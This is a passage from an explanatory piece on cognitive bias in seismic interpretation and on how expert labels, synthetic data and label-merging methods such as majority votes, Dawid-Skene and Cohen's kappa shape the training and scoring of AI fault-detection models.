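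The best reply to the charge of circularity comes from the 2012 study, which scored people against a known answer. Experts who checked whether their structure could have evolved were more often right. The same habit brought people closer to the reference experts in the trial, so it has been linked to accuracy as well as to agreement with experts. Each study also makes up for a weakness in the other, since the 2012 study lacked random assignment and the trial lacked a known answer. However, the studies are not fully independent, because Bond, Lunn and Shipton worked on both, and this weakens the reply. A trial that gave the same instruction to a random half of a group working on a synthetic image would test the claim directly.

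The circularity makes it unclear how much of the change in people's interpretations was towards the truth. It doesn't cast doubt on whether the instruction caused a change, because the team scored both groups in the same way.

### Framing, familiar models and first ideas

Other experiments examined what misleads interpreters. In *Framing bias*, Alcalde, Bond and Randle tested in 2016 whether 761 students, academics and industry professionals would judge the same thing differently because of how it was presented. Participants saw published interpretations next to the original seismic images and rated their confidence in each interpretation from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly allocated different versions, which varied in eight ways, such as thick or thin lines and the label "fault" or "fault?". They tested each variation on two images, making 16 comparisons.

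Twelve of the 16 comparisons showed no significant effect. Adding question marks did not reliably lower confidence, and colour and digital drawing each made a difference on only one of the two images. Only removing the seismic data from behind the interpreter's lines had an effect on both images, lowering confidence by roughly half a point to a point. One participant wondered whether someone had removed the data to hide problems. The paper recommends showing the bare image beside a copy with the interpretation drawn on top, for easy comparison. Because the experiment measured confidence and not accuracy, it cannot show whether people who saw both were better at finding mistakes.

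Framing can have more effect when it concerns risk. *How can geologic decision-making under uncertainty be improved?* (Wilson, Bond and Shipley, 2019) reviews a 1997 study of decisions about hazardous waste, floods and volcanoes. Professional geoscientists changed their preferences when the researchers described the chance of success instead of the equivalent chance of failure, and they were as susceptible to this framing as students were.

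Availability bias may begin with the examples in textbooks. For *The importance of structural model availability on seismic interpretation*, Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2017) counted 946 fault illustrations in ten textbooks. Of these, 45% showed normal faults, which form when rock stretches, and only 11 illustrations showed inversion. Faults were mostly drawn as flat surfaces in introductory chapters and as curved ones in advanced chapters.

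The team also compared interpretations by master's students before and after a two-week course that included a wider range of examples. The share of normal faults fell from 49% to 42%, and the share of inverted faults rose from 23% to 39%. After the course, students drew more curved faults at depth and carried their interpretations further into the unclear parts of the image. There was no control group, so other factors, such as practice with the exercise, could have contributed. The team did not score whether the answers were correct, so students may have become more willing to draw in unclear areas without becoming more accurate there. Textbooks also cannot fully explain the students' first answers, since inversion made up about 1% of the illustrations but 23% of the faults students drew before the course.

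Rankey and Mitchell's experiment had already shown experts anchoring to a first idea. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (Whitehead and Curtis, 2022) reports that two of the six experts changed nothing after receiving data from six more wells and information about the reservoir's geology. Wilson and colleagues quote one who wrote, "looks like I had it nailed."

In *Fault interpretation in seismic reflection data*, Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2019) looked for the same tendency among 161 students. They gave the students an image from north-western Australia, randomly stretched to one of two degrees, and asked them to draw the main faults and one horizon. The stretching had little effect on what students drew, but the direction in which they thought the faults sloped had much more. Of the students who drew faults sloping left and showed how the rock had moved, 35 out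 of 36 drew normal faults. Among those who drew them sloping right, 31 out of 55 drew reverse faults, which form under compression. Some students drew horizons that cut across visible bands of echoes.

Alcalde and colleagues conclude that the students settled on a direction early and fitted everything else to it. This explanation is plausible, but random assignment supports only the finding about stretching. The team did not record the order in which students drew their lines or observe them rejecting contrary evidence. The layers in the image make some combinations of direction and movement much easier to draw than others, so a student who kept an open mind until the end could produce the same consistent answer. The horizons that students drew across visible echoes are better evidence of anchoring because they conflict with the data.

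### Changing the person or changing the task

Wilson and colleagues divide remedies for bias into those that change the person and those that change the conditions in which the person works. The first kind includes training, using a computer model and considering the opposite of one's first idea. Considering alternatives can reduce anchoring and overconfidence, but experts have to notice that they need the method, have the energy to use it and apply it properly. Wilson and colleagues therefore prefer to build the method into the task, and cite the instruction in Macrae's trial as an example. A geologist who has to write down a sequence of movements will struggle to do so if the sequence is impossible, even if they had no doubts beforehand.

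Researchers disagree about how much it helps to tell experts about bias. Alcalde and colleagues (2019) recommend making interpreters aware of it. Wilson and colleagues report that early studies found little benefit from warnings, incentives or feedback, and Whitehead and Curtis argue that experts do not correct their own biases because they are unaware of them. Whitehead and Curtis propose adding points where an expert must stop and complete a set action before continuing. They also think no existing method reliably detects and reduces bias in experts, so the trial's result is promising, but it comes from a single task and does not establish a general remedy.

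### Choosing people to review an AI's output

None of these experiments asked anyone to check the work of an AI system, so applying them to AI oversight is an inference. They suggest that a company hiring people to check a model's fault maps should look for structural geologists who regularly interpret seismic images, and give less weight to seniority. The instructions the company gives reviewers may matter as much as whom it hires, and they are much easier to change. In the trial, one added instruction was enough for a less experienced group to outscore a more experienced one in less time.

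The company could ask reviewers to write down, for each map, a sequence of rock movements that would have put the faults where the model drew them. If a reviewer cannot find one, that is a reason to doubt the map. A map with a possible sequence may still be wrong, since five experts produced five valid interpretations of one image. Also, the people in the trial were explaining their own drawings, whereas a resourceful geologist explaining a model's drawing might invent a history that makes a bad map seem reasonable.

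If the company selected reviewers by how closely they agree with leading experts, its checks would have the same circularity problem, because the reviewers would tend to share those experts' mistakes. The company could instead test candidates on a synthetic image, where the correct answer is known, and use the same image to find out whether its instructions help.

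## How an expert's reading becomes a training label and a test score

A geologist who interprets a seismic image can explain the result with sketches, a written history and a list of doubts. But a model that marks faults usually learns from a copy of the image in which each pixel is labeled "fault" or "not fault". The way someone reduces the geologist's reading to these labels affects both what the model learns and how accurate it later appears.

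*CRACKS* (Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues, 2024) records this step in unusual detail. The researchers wanted to find out whether people with little or no geological training could supply some of the fault labels that geophysicists have no time to draw. They divided a public seismic survey of F3, a 16-by-24-kilometre area of the Dutch North Sea, into 400 vertical sections and had 35 people mark faults on the same sections.

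Of the 35, 26 were novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had never worked with seismic images and watched a five-minute instructional video. Another eight were "practitioners", graduate students who had used seismic data but had not labelled faults. The last was a geophysicist, who marked 7,636 faults, or about 19 per section.

### Choices that shape a label

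Prabhushankar and colleagues had one geophysicist mark the faults, and another might have marked different ones. They note that geophysicists tend to label the faults that matter for their own work. Someone who monitors earthquakes looks for active faults, while someone planning to store carbon dioxide underground looks for faults that seal. Two competent geophysicists could therefore label the same section differently without either misreading it. This matters if a developer later uses the labels for another purpose, because a model trained on them learns to treat every unmarked fault as unbroken rock.

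The geophysicist also had less information than usual. To compare the groups fairly, the team asked for labels based only on the picture and drawn with the same web tool that the novices used. A working geophysicist would normally have specialist software, well records and measurements of rock properties, so these labels may be less accurate. The team says experts may need months to analyse a whole survey, but it expected the labelling task to take four to five hours, or roughly half a minute per section.

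The web tool offered three brushes, for "fault (certain)", "fault (uncertain)" and "no fault (certain)". Nobody could record which way the rock had moved or sketch a second interpretation. With these brushes, the two professionals who disagreed about the direction of movement on the same faults in the 2007 image could have produced identical labels.

### Checking whether people agree with themselves

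To test whether each person would mark the same section the same way again, the team secretly included two extra copies of each of two sections in every batch of 20. Each person who finished the task therefore saw 40 sections three times. The geophysicist's repeated markings matched each other more closely than those of the average novice or practitioner on all three measures of similarity.

This check can catch carelessness but not consistent mistakes. Someone who always continues faults too far down will do so all three times and get an excellent result. Prabhushankar and colleagues acknowledge that consistent labels may still be biased. They paid a one-dollar bonus for each batch in which a person's repeated markings were similar enough. The bonus gave people a reason to concentrate, but it could also have encouraged them to mark only the obvious faults, which are easier to draw the same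 way twice.

### What happens to "uncertain"

The geophysicist was certain about far fewer faults than the novices were.

| Group | Marked as certain | Marked as uncertain | Share certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysicist | 850 | 6,786 | 11% |
| Practitioners | 11,376 | 36,688 | 24% |
| Novices | 84,650 | 91,379 | 48% |

These figures come from the paper's table of labels. The paper's text instead gives 815 certain faults for the geophysicist, or 14.5%. The 815 seems to be a mistake for 118, because the team used 815 of the geophysicist's faults for training in total, and 118 of those, or 14.5%, were certain.

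The team collected no data that could explain the difference in confidence. Novices may have been more certain because they knew less about what else can break up the bands in a seismic image. The "uncertain" label was also ambiguous, because the instructions applied it both to faults that were only partly visible and to faults that the person could not fully confirm. A geophysicist who was sure a fault existed but could not see where it ended might have chosen the same brush as one who doubted there was a fault.

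In the main experiments, the team counted certain and uncertain marks equally as faults. This discarded the uncertainty recorded in 89% of the geophysicist's labels, so a model was penalized equally for missing a doubtful fault and an obvious one. Leaving out the uncertain marks would instead have taught the model that those places contained no fault. A developer could avoid both problems by excluding the doubtful areas from training and scoring, but the score would then cover only the easier parts of the image.

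The team also tried giving the marks that novices and practitioners were certain about one and a half times the weight of those they were uncertain about. A model trained on these weighted marks and then on the geophysicist's labels was no better at finding faults than one trained on the geophysicist's labels alone. Recording confidence might still be useful when the people marking faults can judge their own reliability, but the experiment did not test this.

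### Scoring models against one geophysicist

To test the labels, the team drew a box around each marked fault and trained YOLOv5, a widely used program for finding objects in pictures, to predict the boxes. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with one of the geophysicist's boxes was more than half the area the two covered together. The detection score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses faults or adds extra ones. In a harder version, the model had to trace the shape of each fault.

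The team used the geophysicist's labels from 40 sections for training and kept the other 6,821 faults for testing. They trained a separate model on the labels from each novice and each practitioner, and averaged the scores within each group. They then fine-tuned these models by training them further on a smaller set of examples, the geophysicist's 40 sections.

| Labels used for training | Detection | Tracing |
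|---|---|---|
| Geophysicist only | 0.425 | 0.145 |
| Novice only (average) | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Practitioner only (average) | 0.278 | 0.074 |
| Novice, then geophysicist (average) | 0.460 | 0.146 |
| Practitioner, then geophysicist (average) | 0.466 | 0.152 |

Prabhushankar and colleagues conclude that labels from non-experts significantly improve fault detection when combined with a few expert labels. The scores support this if the aim is to predict what this geophysicist would mark. However, the geophysicist supplied all the test labels, so a higher score only means that a model came closer to those markings. If a novice correctly spotted a fault that the geophysicist had missed, a model that learned to find it would have scored lower for marking it.

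The same problem makes it hard to say how much better the geophysicist's labels were for training. A model trained on them could pick up the geophysicist's personal habits, such as where to end a faint fault, and score higher on the test for it, an advantage the practitioners' models didn't have. A second geophysicist could separate skill from habit by labelling the test sections independently. The team planned to add labels from more experts over time.

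The models also trained on different sets of images. Those that started with a novice's or practitioner's labels used that person's labels for all 400 sections, including the test sections. The model that used only the geophysicist's labels trained on just 40 sections. The team chose this arrangement because a company often has images of a whole area but expert labels for only a small part of it. Some of the rise from 0.425 to 0.466 may come from training on the test images, and that part would not carry over to a new survey.

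### The arithmetic of imperfect labels

A simpler task shows how wrong labels distort a score. Suppose a model looks at many images and says whether each contains a fault, and an expert has labelled the same images. The model is right on a share *a* of the images, and the expert is right on a share *e*. As there are only two possible answers, the model and the expert agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

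measured score = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)

If a model is right on 95% of the images and the expert's labels are right on 80%, the model scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. It appears to be wrong on 23% of the images when it is wrong on 5%. Even a perfect model would score 80%, because it would be marked wrong each time the expert was wrong.

A developer who knew the expert's accuracy could undo the distortion:

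a = (measured score − (1 − e)) / (2e − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.77 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.95. If the errors are independent and the labels are right more than half the time, models also keep their ranking, but the gaps between them shrink. With labels that are 80% accurate, a true gap of ten percentage points shrinks to six.

None of this holds if a model has learned to make the expert's mistakes. In the table, the expert labelled 80 of the 100 images correctly.

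| Model | Truly right | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Errors independent of the expert's | 95% | 77% |
| Right on 76 of the 80 correctly labelled images, repeats 15 of the expert's 20 mistakes | 81% | 91% |
| Copies the expert every time | 80% | 100% |

The model that copies the expert gets the highest score even though it is the least accurate of the four. A model trained on one person's labels and tested on more labels from the same person is at particular risk of scoring well by copying, because it has had many chances to learn that person's mistakes.

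The formula cannot turn the 0.425 from the North Sea experiment into a true accuracy, because finding faults is not a yes-or-no question and nobody knows how often the geophysicist was right.

### Labels taken from old reports

Some developers use experts' existing readings instead of asking for new labels. Companies that drill boreholes often keep photographs of the core, the cylinder of rock that the drill brings up, and a geologist's report describing it. Imdad, Khan and colleagues (2026) used such an archive from Australia in *Automated Borehole Core Analysis with Report-Derived Weak Labels and Supervised Crack Segmentation*. Their software extracted the geologists' entries from the digital reports and matched them to the photographs by borehole and depth.

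One entry gave the spacing between natural cracks, which engineers use to design tunnels and slopes. The geologist had picked one of six categories, from 10 to 3,000 millimetres, by eye, without measuring every gap. Each entry covered a whole interval, but the model learned from pieces about 100 millimetres long, so a label that was fair for the interval could be wrong for a particular piece.

To remove doubtful labels, the team checked 100 pieces in each category by hand. They then used software to find the five checked pieces most similar to each remaining training piece, and dropped the training piece if most of the five belonged to a different category. This removed 5,723 of 35,610 pieces, or 16%. The filter probably caught many mistakes, but it could also have dropped correctly labeled pieces of unusual-looking rock. It would have missed any mistake that the checkers also made.

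The team also wrote programs that used fixed rules to estimate the tilt of the rock layers and the colour of the rock. On 1,200 images, the programs matched the geologists' reports 75.4% of the time for tilt and 84.7% for colour. Neither program was trained on the reports, so neither could have learned the geologists' mistakes. The tilt program and the reports disagreed on 24.6% of the images, so their error rates must add up to at least 24.6%.

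The result doesn't show how much of that 24.6% comes from the program's errors and how much from errors in the reports. If the reports were always right, the program would be right 75% of the time. If the reports were right only 85% of the time, and the program's errors were independent of theirs and almost never matched them, the program would be right about 89% of the time. Independence is doubtful, because the program did worst on broken core, which is probably harder for geologists too.

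Imdad and colleagues acknowledge that "the reference is the log report, not the rock." They had no independent measurements, and say that someone would have to re-examine the same core to find out how far the reports can be trusted. They also argue that comparisons between models remain valid because every model is scored against the same reference. That is true if the models' errors are unrelated to the geologists' errors. But if some models have picked up more of the geologists' mistakes than others, the comparison can rank them wrongly, as in the table of 100 images.

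Decisions about what to label can also turn correct answers into errors. For a separate model that outlined cracks, the team labelled 5,087 images by hand but left out cracks that touched the white depth markers stuck to the core. When a model correctly found one of these cracks, the test counted it as a false alarm.

### When experts have not agreed on the categories

Geologists broadly agree on what a fault is, but not on what counts as a seismic facies, a part of an image where the echoes have a similar strength, continuity and pattern. Facies often reflect the environment in which the sediment settled, such as a river delta or a deep sea floor. In *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding*, Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026) review ten years of work on AI for reading seismic images and publish baselines, which are standard models for other researchers to compare their own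 against. The baselines cover several tasks, including finding faults, but the team decided not to provide one for facies.

They explain that the boundaries between facies depend on the interpreter, the purpose of the work and the local geology. Published studies differ in the number of classes, their names and how they interpret the rock. Suppose one study treats 30% of an image as a single facies and another divides the same area into two equal parts. A model that is perfect under the first scheme could score at most 85% under the second without having misread anything. A single baseline would encourage researchers to compare scores based on different classification schemes.

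Dou and colleagues want the field to agree on labelling guidelines and a hierarchy of labels, so that two people could agree on a broad class even if they disagree about its subdivisions. Shared standards would make scores easier to compare, but the labels could still be wrong.

### Line width and choice of score

Public fault labels are scarce, so a few people's markings can have a large influence. In *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models*, Quesada, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted 74 data sets used for marking faults. Only eight had images and labels that anyone could download, and four of those were synthetic. The team considered two of the four real sets suitable for testing models pixel by pixel: the North Sea set by Prabhushankar and colleagues and an Australian one called Thebe. One geophysicist's half-blind readings of F3 are therefore part of a benchmark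 that covers more than 200 combinations of model and training data.

Even the thickness of an expert's pen affects the results. Many researchers score fault maps with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the predicted and labelled pixels overlap:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both) / (pixels in the prediction + pixels in the label)

If the predicted and labelled faults are parallel lines of the same width *w*, and the prediction is *d* pixels to one side, the score is 1 − d/w. A two-pixel error gives 0.33 when the lines are three pixels wide and 0.80 when they are ten. People had drawn the faults in the two real data sets much thicker than the lines in the synthetic one, so Quesada and colleagues thinned them all to a similar width before comparing models.

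Which model is better can also depend on the score used. In one comparison, the prediction that looked closer to the labelled faults got a slightly worse Dice score, 0.1325 against 0.1342, but its average distance from the labelled faults was much smaller, 29.0 against 72.5. A developer could make either model look better by reporting only one of these scores.

### Synthetic images and their makers' assumptions

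A developer can avoid the labeller by training a model on synthetic images, because the program that makes them also records exactly where it put each fault. In their review, Dou and colleagues trace the wide use of this method to FaultSeg3D, which Xinming Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019. Wu's team trained a model on about 200 small synthetic blocks of rock, and Dou and colleagues report that it worked well on several real surveys. Wu also co-wrote the review.

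The labels are exact, but someone still has to decide what faults look like, how many there are, how sharply they bend and what kind of noise covers them. In one public synthetic set, every image contains a single straight fault that crosses the whole image. A model trained only on those images would have no examples of faults that branch or fade out. Data sets can also share assumptions. Quesada and colleagues note that two of the other public synthetic sets come from the process that produced FaultSeg3D, so a model's scores on all three come from much the same test.

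Evidence is mixed on how well models trained on synthetic images work on real rock. Prabhushankar and colleagues ran one such model on their North Sea sections. They found that it responded to image textures and missed the finer detail of the faults, but they showed only a few examples, which they judged against their geophysicist's labels. Quesada and colleagues trained U-Net, a common type of image model, on each of three data sets and tested each version on all three. The table gives the Dice scores.

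| Trained on | Tested on FaultSeg3D (synthetic) | Tested on the North Sea set | Tested on Thebe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaultSeg3D (synthetic) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| North Sea set | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Thebe | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Each model did best on the kind of data it had trained on. Pretraining on synthetic images before fine-tuning on the North Sea labels raised the North Sea score to 0.38. The same pretraining did not help on Thebe, where the score was 0.16, compared with 0.18 for training on Thebe alone. These differences cannot be attributed to the labels alone, because the datasets also differ in image contrast and rock structure.

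Quesada and colleagues also measured the shapes of the predicted faults and found that models reproduce the style of their latest training data. Models trained only on Thebe predicted faults with 1.65 times the total length of the labelled faults. After fine-tuning on the North Sea set, which has shorter and more broken faults, the total fell to 0.56 times the labelled length. After fine-tuning on synthetic images, it was 0.70 times the labelled length, and the predicted faults were in about five times as many pieces as the labelled ones. The number of pieces fits the training-style explanation less well, since the synthetic faults themselves come in few pieces.

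Synthetic images also cause a problem when developers use them for testing. Dou and colleagues report numerical scores for their baselines only on synthetic data, because no real survey has a complete set of correct answers. They warn that these scores help to rank methods but don't estimate performance in the field. If the same program makes the training and test images, a model's score rises when its output matches that program's assumptions, much as the copying model's score rose when it repeated the expert's mistakes.

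### How developers train current seismic models

Developers now usually combine several sources of training data. In *Geological Everything Model 3D*, Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on more than 500 unlabeled real seismic surveys by hiding parts of each one and having the model fill them in, which taught it what seismic images look like. They then fine-tuned it on synthetic examples with exact labels so that it could mark faults, trace layers and estimate rock properties.

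Human judgement enters this system both when a geologist uses it and when its makers train it. A geologist can guide the finished model with a rough sketch, a marked area or measurements from a well, and the model extends that guidance through the rest of the survey. If the geologist marks the wrong feature, the model may spread the mistake over a large volume of rock. The model also reflects its makers' assumptions, because a second network that had learned geological features from synthetic examples helped steer it towards plausible results during fine-tuning. The team acknowledge that synthetic data often lacks the complexity of real geology.

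TNO, a Dutch research organisation, uses a similar mixture in its search for underground heat. *An AI-assisted conditioning and geological interpretation workflow* (Carpentier, van Wees and colleagues, 2026) maps faults beneath Waalwijk in the Netherlands with a model trained on synthetic faults and on labels for 1% of the lines in the F3 survey. The paper describes the resulting faults as consistent and plausible, which is a specialist judgement rather than a comparison with a known answer.

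To map rock layers near Leeuwarden, the team trained an AI model on horizons, the boundaries between layers, from only 11 lines of the survey. The horizons came from a national model whose shallow part was based only on boreholes, and in many places they did not follow the echoes in the seismic image. The AI model reproduced this mismatch across an area of 28 by 15 kilometres. The team then built a tool that let a person redraw the horizons and snap them to the nearest strong echo, and retrained the model on the corrected labels. The retrained model placed the top of one layer along its echo and also picked out an Ice Age valley.

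Carpentier and colleagues report that training on synthetic data always works well, while results with real data vary because the labels are sometimes inconsistent or wrong. Synthetic labels are easier to learn partly because one program made them all by the same rules, but real faults may not follow those rules. The team still wants experienced interpreters to check what the predicted layers and faults mean geologically.

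## Combining labels from experts who disagree

A developer who asks several geologists to label the same seismic image will often get different answers, but most training programs are designed for a single answer. Each way of merging the answers relies on an assumption about why the geologists disagreed. If that assumption is false, the merged labels can be worse than a single expert's.

### Majority votes

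The simplest method is to take a vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group's vote is more reliable than one person's judgement. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, covers a majority vote between two options and makes two assumptions about the voters. They are competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. The chance of a correct majority is

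P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where n is the number of voters (odd, to avoid ties), p is each voter's chance of being right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right.

| Each voter's chance of being right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 15% |

A bigger group helps competent voters and makes things worse for incompetent ones.

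Geologists usually choose among more than two possible histories, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes if it is the most common. In the 2007 experiment, the most common answer was wrong. Of the participants whose answers the team could classify, 38% chose thrusting and 31% chose inversion, the correct answer. If we draw three of these people at random, the chance that at least two give an answer with share p is 3p² − 2p³. Thrusting therefore gets a majority about 33% of the time and inversion about 23%. Most of the remaining panels give three different answers. Thrusting beats inversion in about 80% of panels of 101 people and in more than 99% of panels of 1,001.

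A panel given more context than one printed image might not favor the same answer. The order would reverse if enough of the participants with unclear answers meant inversion.

### When experts are not independent

Competent experts may still violate the second assumption because they all rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the votes in many expert panels depend on the truth only through shared evidence. The majority of a large panel is then right only as often as the evidence is not misleading. If seismic images point the wrong way for one structure in five, adding interpreters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

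Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) describe a fundamental tension between competence and independence in their review *Jury Theorems*. For example, an interpreter of seismic images may be right more than half the time across many images, but different interpreters' mistakes will cluster on the misleading images, so the mistakes are not independent. On a single misleading image, the interpreters' remaining differences may well be independent, but most of the interpreters are more likely to be wrong than right.

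*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents, gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If N voters are each right with probability p, the share of correct votes has variance

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' being right. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. It follows that N voters provide only as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten experts are worth 3.6 independent experts, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five.

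Votes can also hide failures on rare cases, as *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) points out. Suppose 5 images in 100 contain a fault, and each of three experts independently spots it 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The majority vote is right on about 97% of the images but misses 65% of the faults, while each expert alone misses 60%.

### Estimating each expert's accuracy from the votes

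A developer could give better experts more weight, but measuring their accuracy seems to require the true answers that the experts were hired to supply. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to measure accuracy without those answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that they wanted to estimate patients' "true response" from recorded answers.

Their model assumes that each image has one true but unknown answer. Each expert has an error table, which lists how often they give each possible answer for each true one. An expert might label 90% of real faults as faults, for instance, but also 30% of channel edges. The key assumption, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) highlights, is that experts' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. The method then alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the tables:

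1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and fill in each expert's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for each image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, following the formulas in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the probability that an image's true answer is k is proportional to

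πₖ × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θₘ

where πₖ is the estimated share of images whose answer is k. Each θ comes from one expert's table and is the chance that this expert would give the answer they gave if k were true. When step 2 comes round again, each image counts towards the tables in proportion to these probabilities.

Suppose experts A, B and C each judge whether each of 100 images contains a fault, and half of the images do. For simplicity, assume each expert is equally accurate on images with and without faults, so that a single number can replace each expert's error table. A's true accuracy is 95%, B's and C's are each 70%, and their errors are independent. On average, all three agree on 47 images, A disagrees with the other two on 11, and B and C each disagree with the other two on 21.

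Judged against the majority vote, A looks 89% accurate and the other two look 79% accurate. When A stands alone, the chance that A is right is then

(0.89 × 0.21²) / (0.89 × 0.21² + 0.11 × 0.79²) = 0.36

The majority's answer is still the more likely one on those 11 images, but its estimated probability is now only 64%, so B and C get less credit for agreeing on it. Their estimated accuracy falls to 75%, while A's is 88%, and the estimated chance that A is right when it disagrees with both of them rises to 46%. That chance passes 50% after one more round and eventually settles at 78%, and the estimated accuracies settle at the true values. The final labels match A's on the 11 images and are right 95% of the time overall, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

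The method can find the best expert here because B and C each match A on 68 images but match each other on only 58. If errors are independent, the expert whom the others match most often must be the most accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports gains of a similar size with simulated labellers. Dawid and Skene's method beat majority voting by 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points when labellers' error rates differed between two classes. In a separate simulation, where no labeller did worse than chance, the gain was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

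### What happens when experts share an error

Now suppose that A is always right, while B and C learned from the same teacher and make many of the same mistakes.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 images | 60 images |
| A stands alone | 11 | 30 |
| B stands alone | 21 | 5 |
| C stands alone | 21 | 5 |
| True accuracy of A, B and C | 95%, 70%, 70% | 100%, 65%, 65% |
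| Estimated accuracy of A, B and C | 95%, 70%, 70% | 67%, 95%, 95% |

The model rates A, the only reliable expert, as the worst of the three. On the 30 images where A alone is right, it assigns the wrong answer a 99% probability. A simple majority vote would also get these images wrong, but the two-to-one split would at least indicate some doubt.

More careful arithmetic would not expose the false explanation, because three experts who err independently, with accuracies of 67%, 95% and 95%, would produce exactly these counts on average. To find out that A is the good expert, somebody would have to test all three on images with known answers.

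*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies the same problem in AI models that judge other models' outputs. In one example with three judges, judges 1 and 3 usually vote together, whether the correct answer is yes or no. On one item, judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. A method that assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 96.8%, even with the correct error rates for each judge. The true probability is 3.8%, because that pattern of votes almost never occurs when the answer is yes.

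Their remedy adds a term for each pair of judges:

P(votes | truth) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, hⱼ reflects that judge's own tendency to vote yes, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. The second sum counts each pair once. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that in some cases where every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence keeps making errors at a fixed rate however many judges vote.

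They tested the remedy with six AI judges. Compared with a weighted majority vote, it raised accuracy from 82% to 90% at judging whether a passage answered a question, from 72% to 79% at spotting toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at checking summaries. The method doesn't need the correct answers, but in these tests it estimated the judges' habits from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task that all six had judged. AI judges can provide that many votes cheaply, whereas a handful of geologists would rarely label so many of the same images.

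### Cohen's kappa

Developers often report how well their experts agree before merging the labels. Plain agreement can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything a fault will agree most of the time even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of images one person puts in a category times the share the other person puts in it, added up over all the categories. In the shared-error example, B and C each say "fault" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. They agree on 90 images out of 100, so their kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A agrees with each of them on 65 images, so A's kappa with each is 0.3. A company that used kappa to identify and remove poor labellers would dismiss A.

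Real specialists can score much lower than B and C. In *HistoBreastCAD*, a study of AI for classifying breast tissue, two readers agreed on 63 of 95 images (66%), with a kappa of 0.51. But a high kappa does not guarantee accuracy. In *A cell comparative multiple instance learning network guided by image quality assessment*, five experienced cytopathologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, screened cervical samples. Their kappa, using a version for more than two people, was 0.87, but their average accuracy was only 77%. If both figures cover the same samples, they must have shared most of their mistakes.

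### Discussion, soft labels and separate models

Those cytopathologists also adjudicated their labels. Each worked alone at first, then they checked one another's work and settled disagreements through discussion and reference materials. Adjudication corrects slips well, since someone who overlooked a cell can see it once a colleague points it out. It is less useful when two experts have coherent but different readings of the same image, because talking adds no evidence about the rock or the patient, and the more senior or persuasive person may prevail.

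A single final label also doesn't show how close the decision was. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters graded 1,018 images. They all agreed on 480 and decided 536 by a two-to-one vote. Training a model only on the final labels would treat both groups as equally certain.

A soft label keeps the split by recording the share of experts who gave each answer. The classifiable answers from 2007 would give thrusting 38%, inversion 31% and everything else 31%. A developer can train a model to minimise

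loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

where qₖ is the share of experts who chose answer k and pₖ is the model's probability for it. For a single image, the loss is lowest when the two match. The true answer therefore survives, although thrusting still comes first. The shares describe what experts think, so the model's 38% is a prediction about geologists and may be a poor estimate of the chance that the rock was thrust.

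With few experts, the share of votes for each label is also crude, since three people can only produce 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared ways of training models on a set of everyday photographs. When each photograph had only a few votes, models did better when trained on individual votes, taken in turn or at random, than on the shares. When the full spread of votes was available, the methods performed equally well.

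A developer can also train a model to predict each expert's answers separately. This preserves each expert's judgments, but it requires many labels from every expert, and someone still has to decide whose predicted answer to use.

The methods differ most when the answers reflect two incompatible ideas. Suppose ten geologists interpret the same section. Six draw a fault that slopes left, and four draw one that slopes right and crosses the same area.

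| Method | Result | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The left-sloping fault | The other fault and the size of the minority |
| Dawid and Skene | Probably the left-sloping fault, with high confidence | The other fault, along with trust in the four who drew it |
| Adjudication | Whichever fault the group settles on | The other fault, unless someone saves the first drawings |
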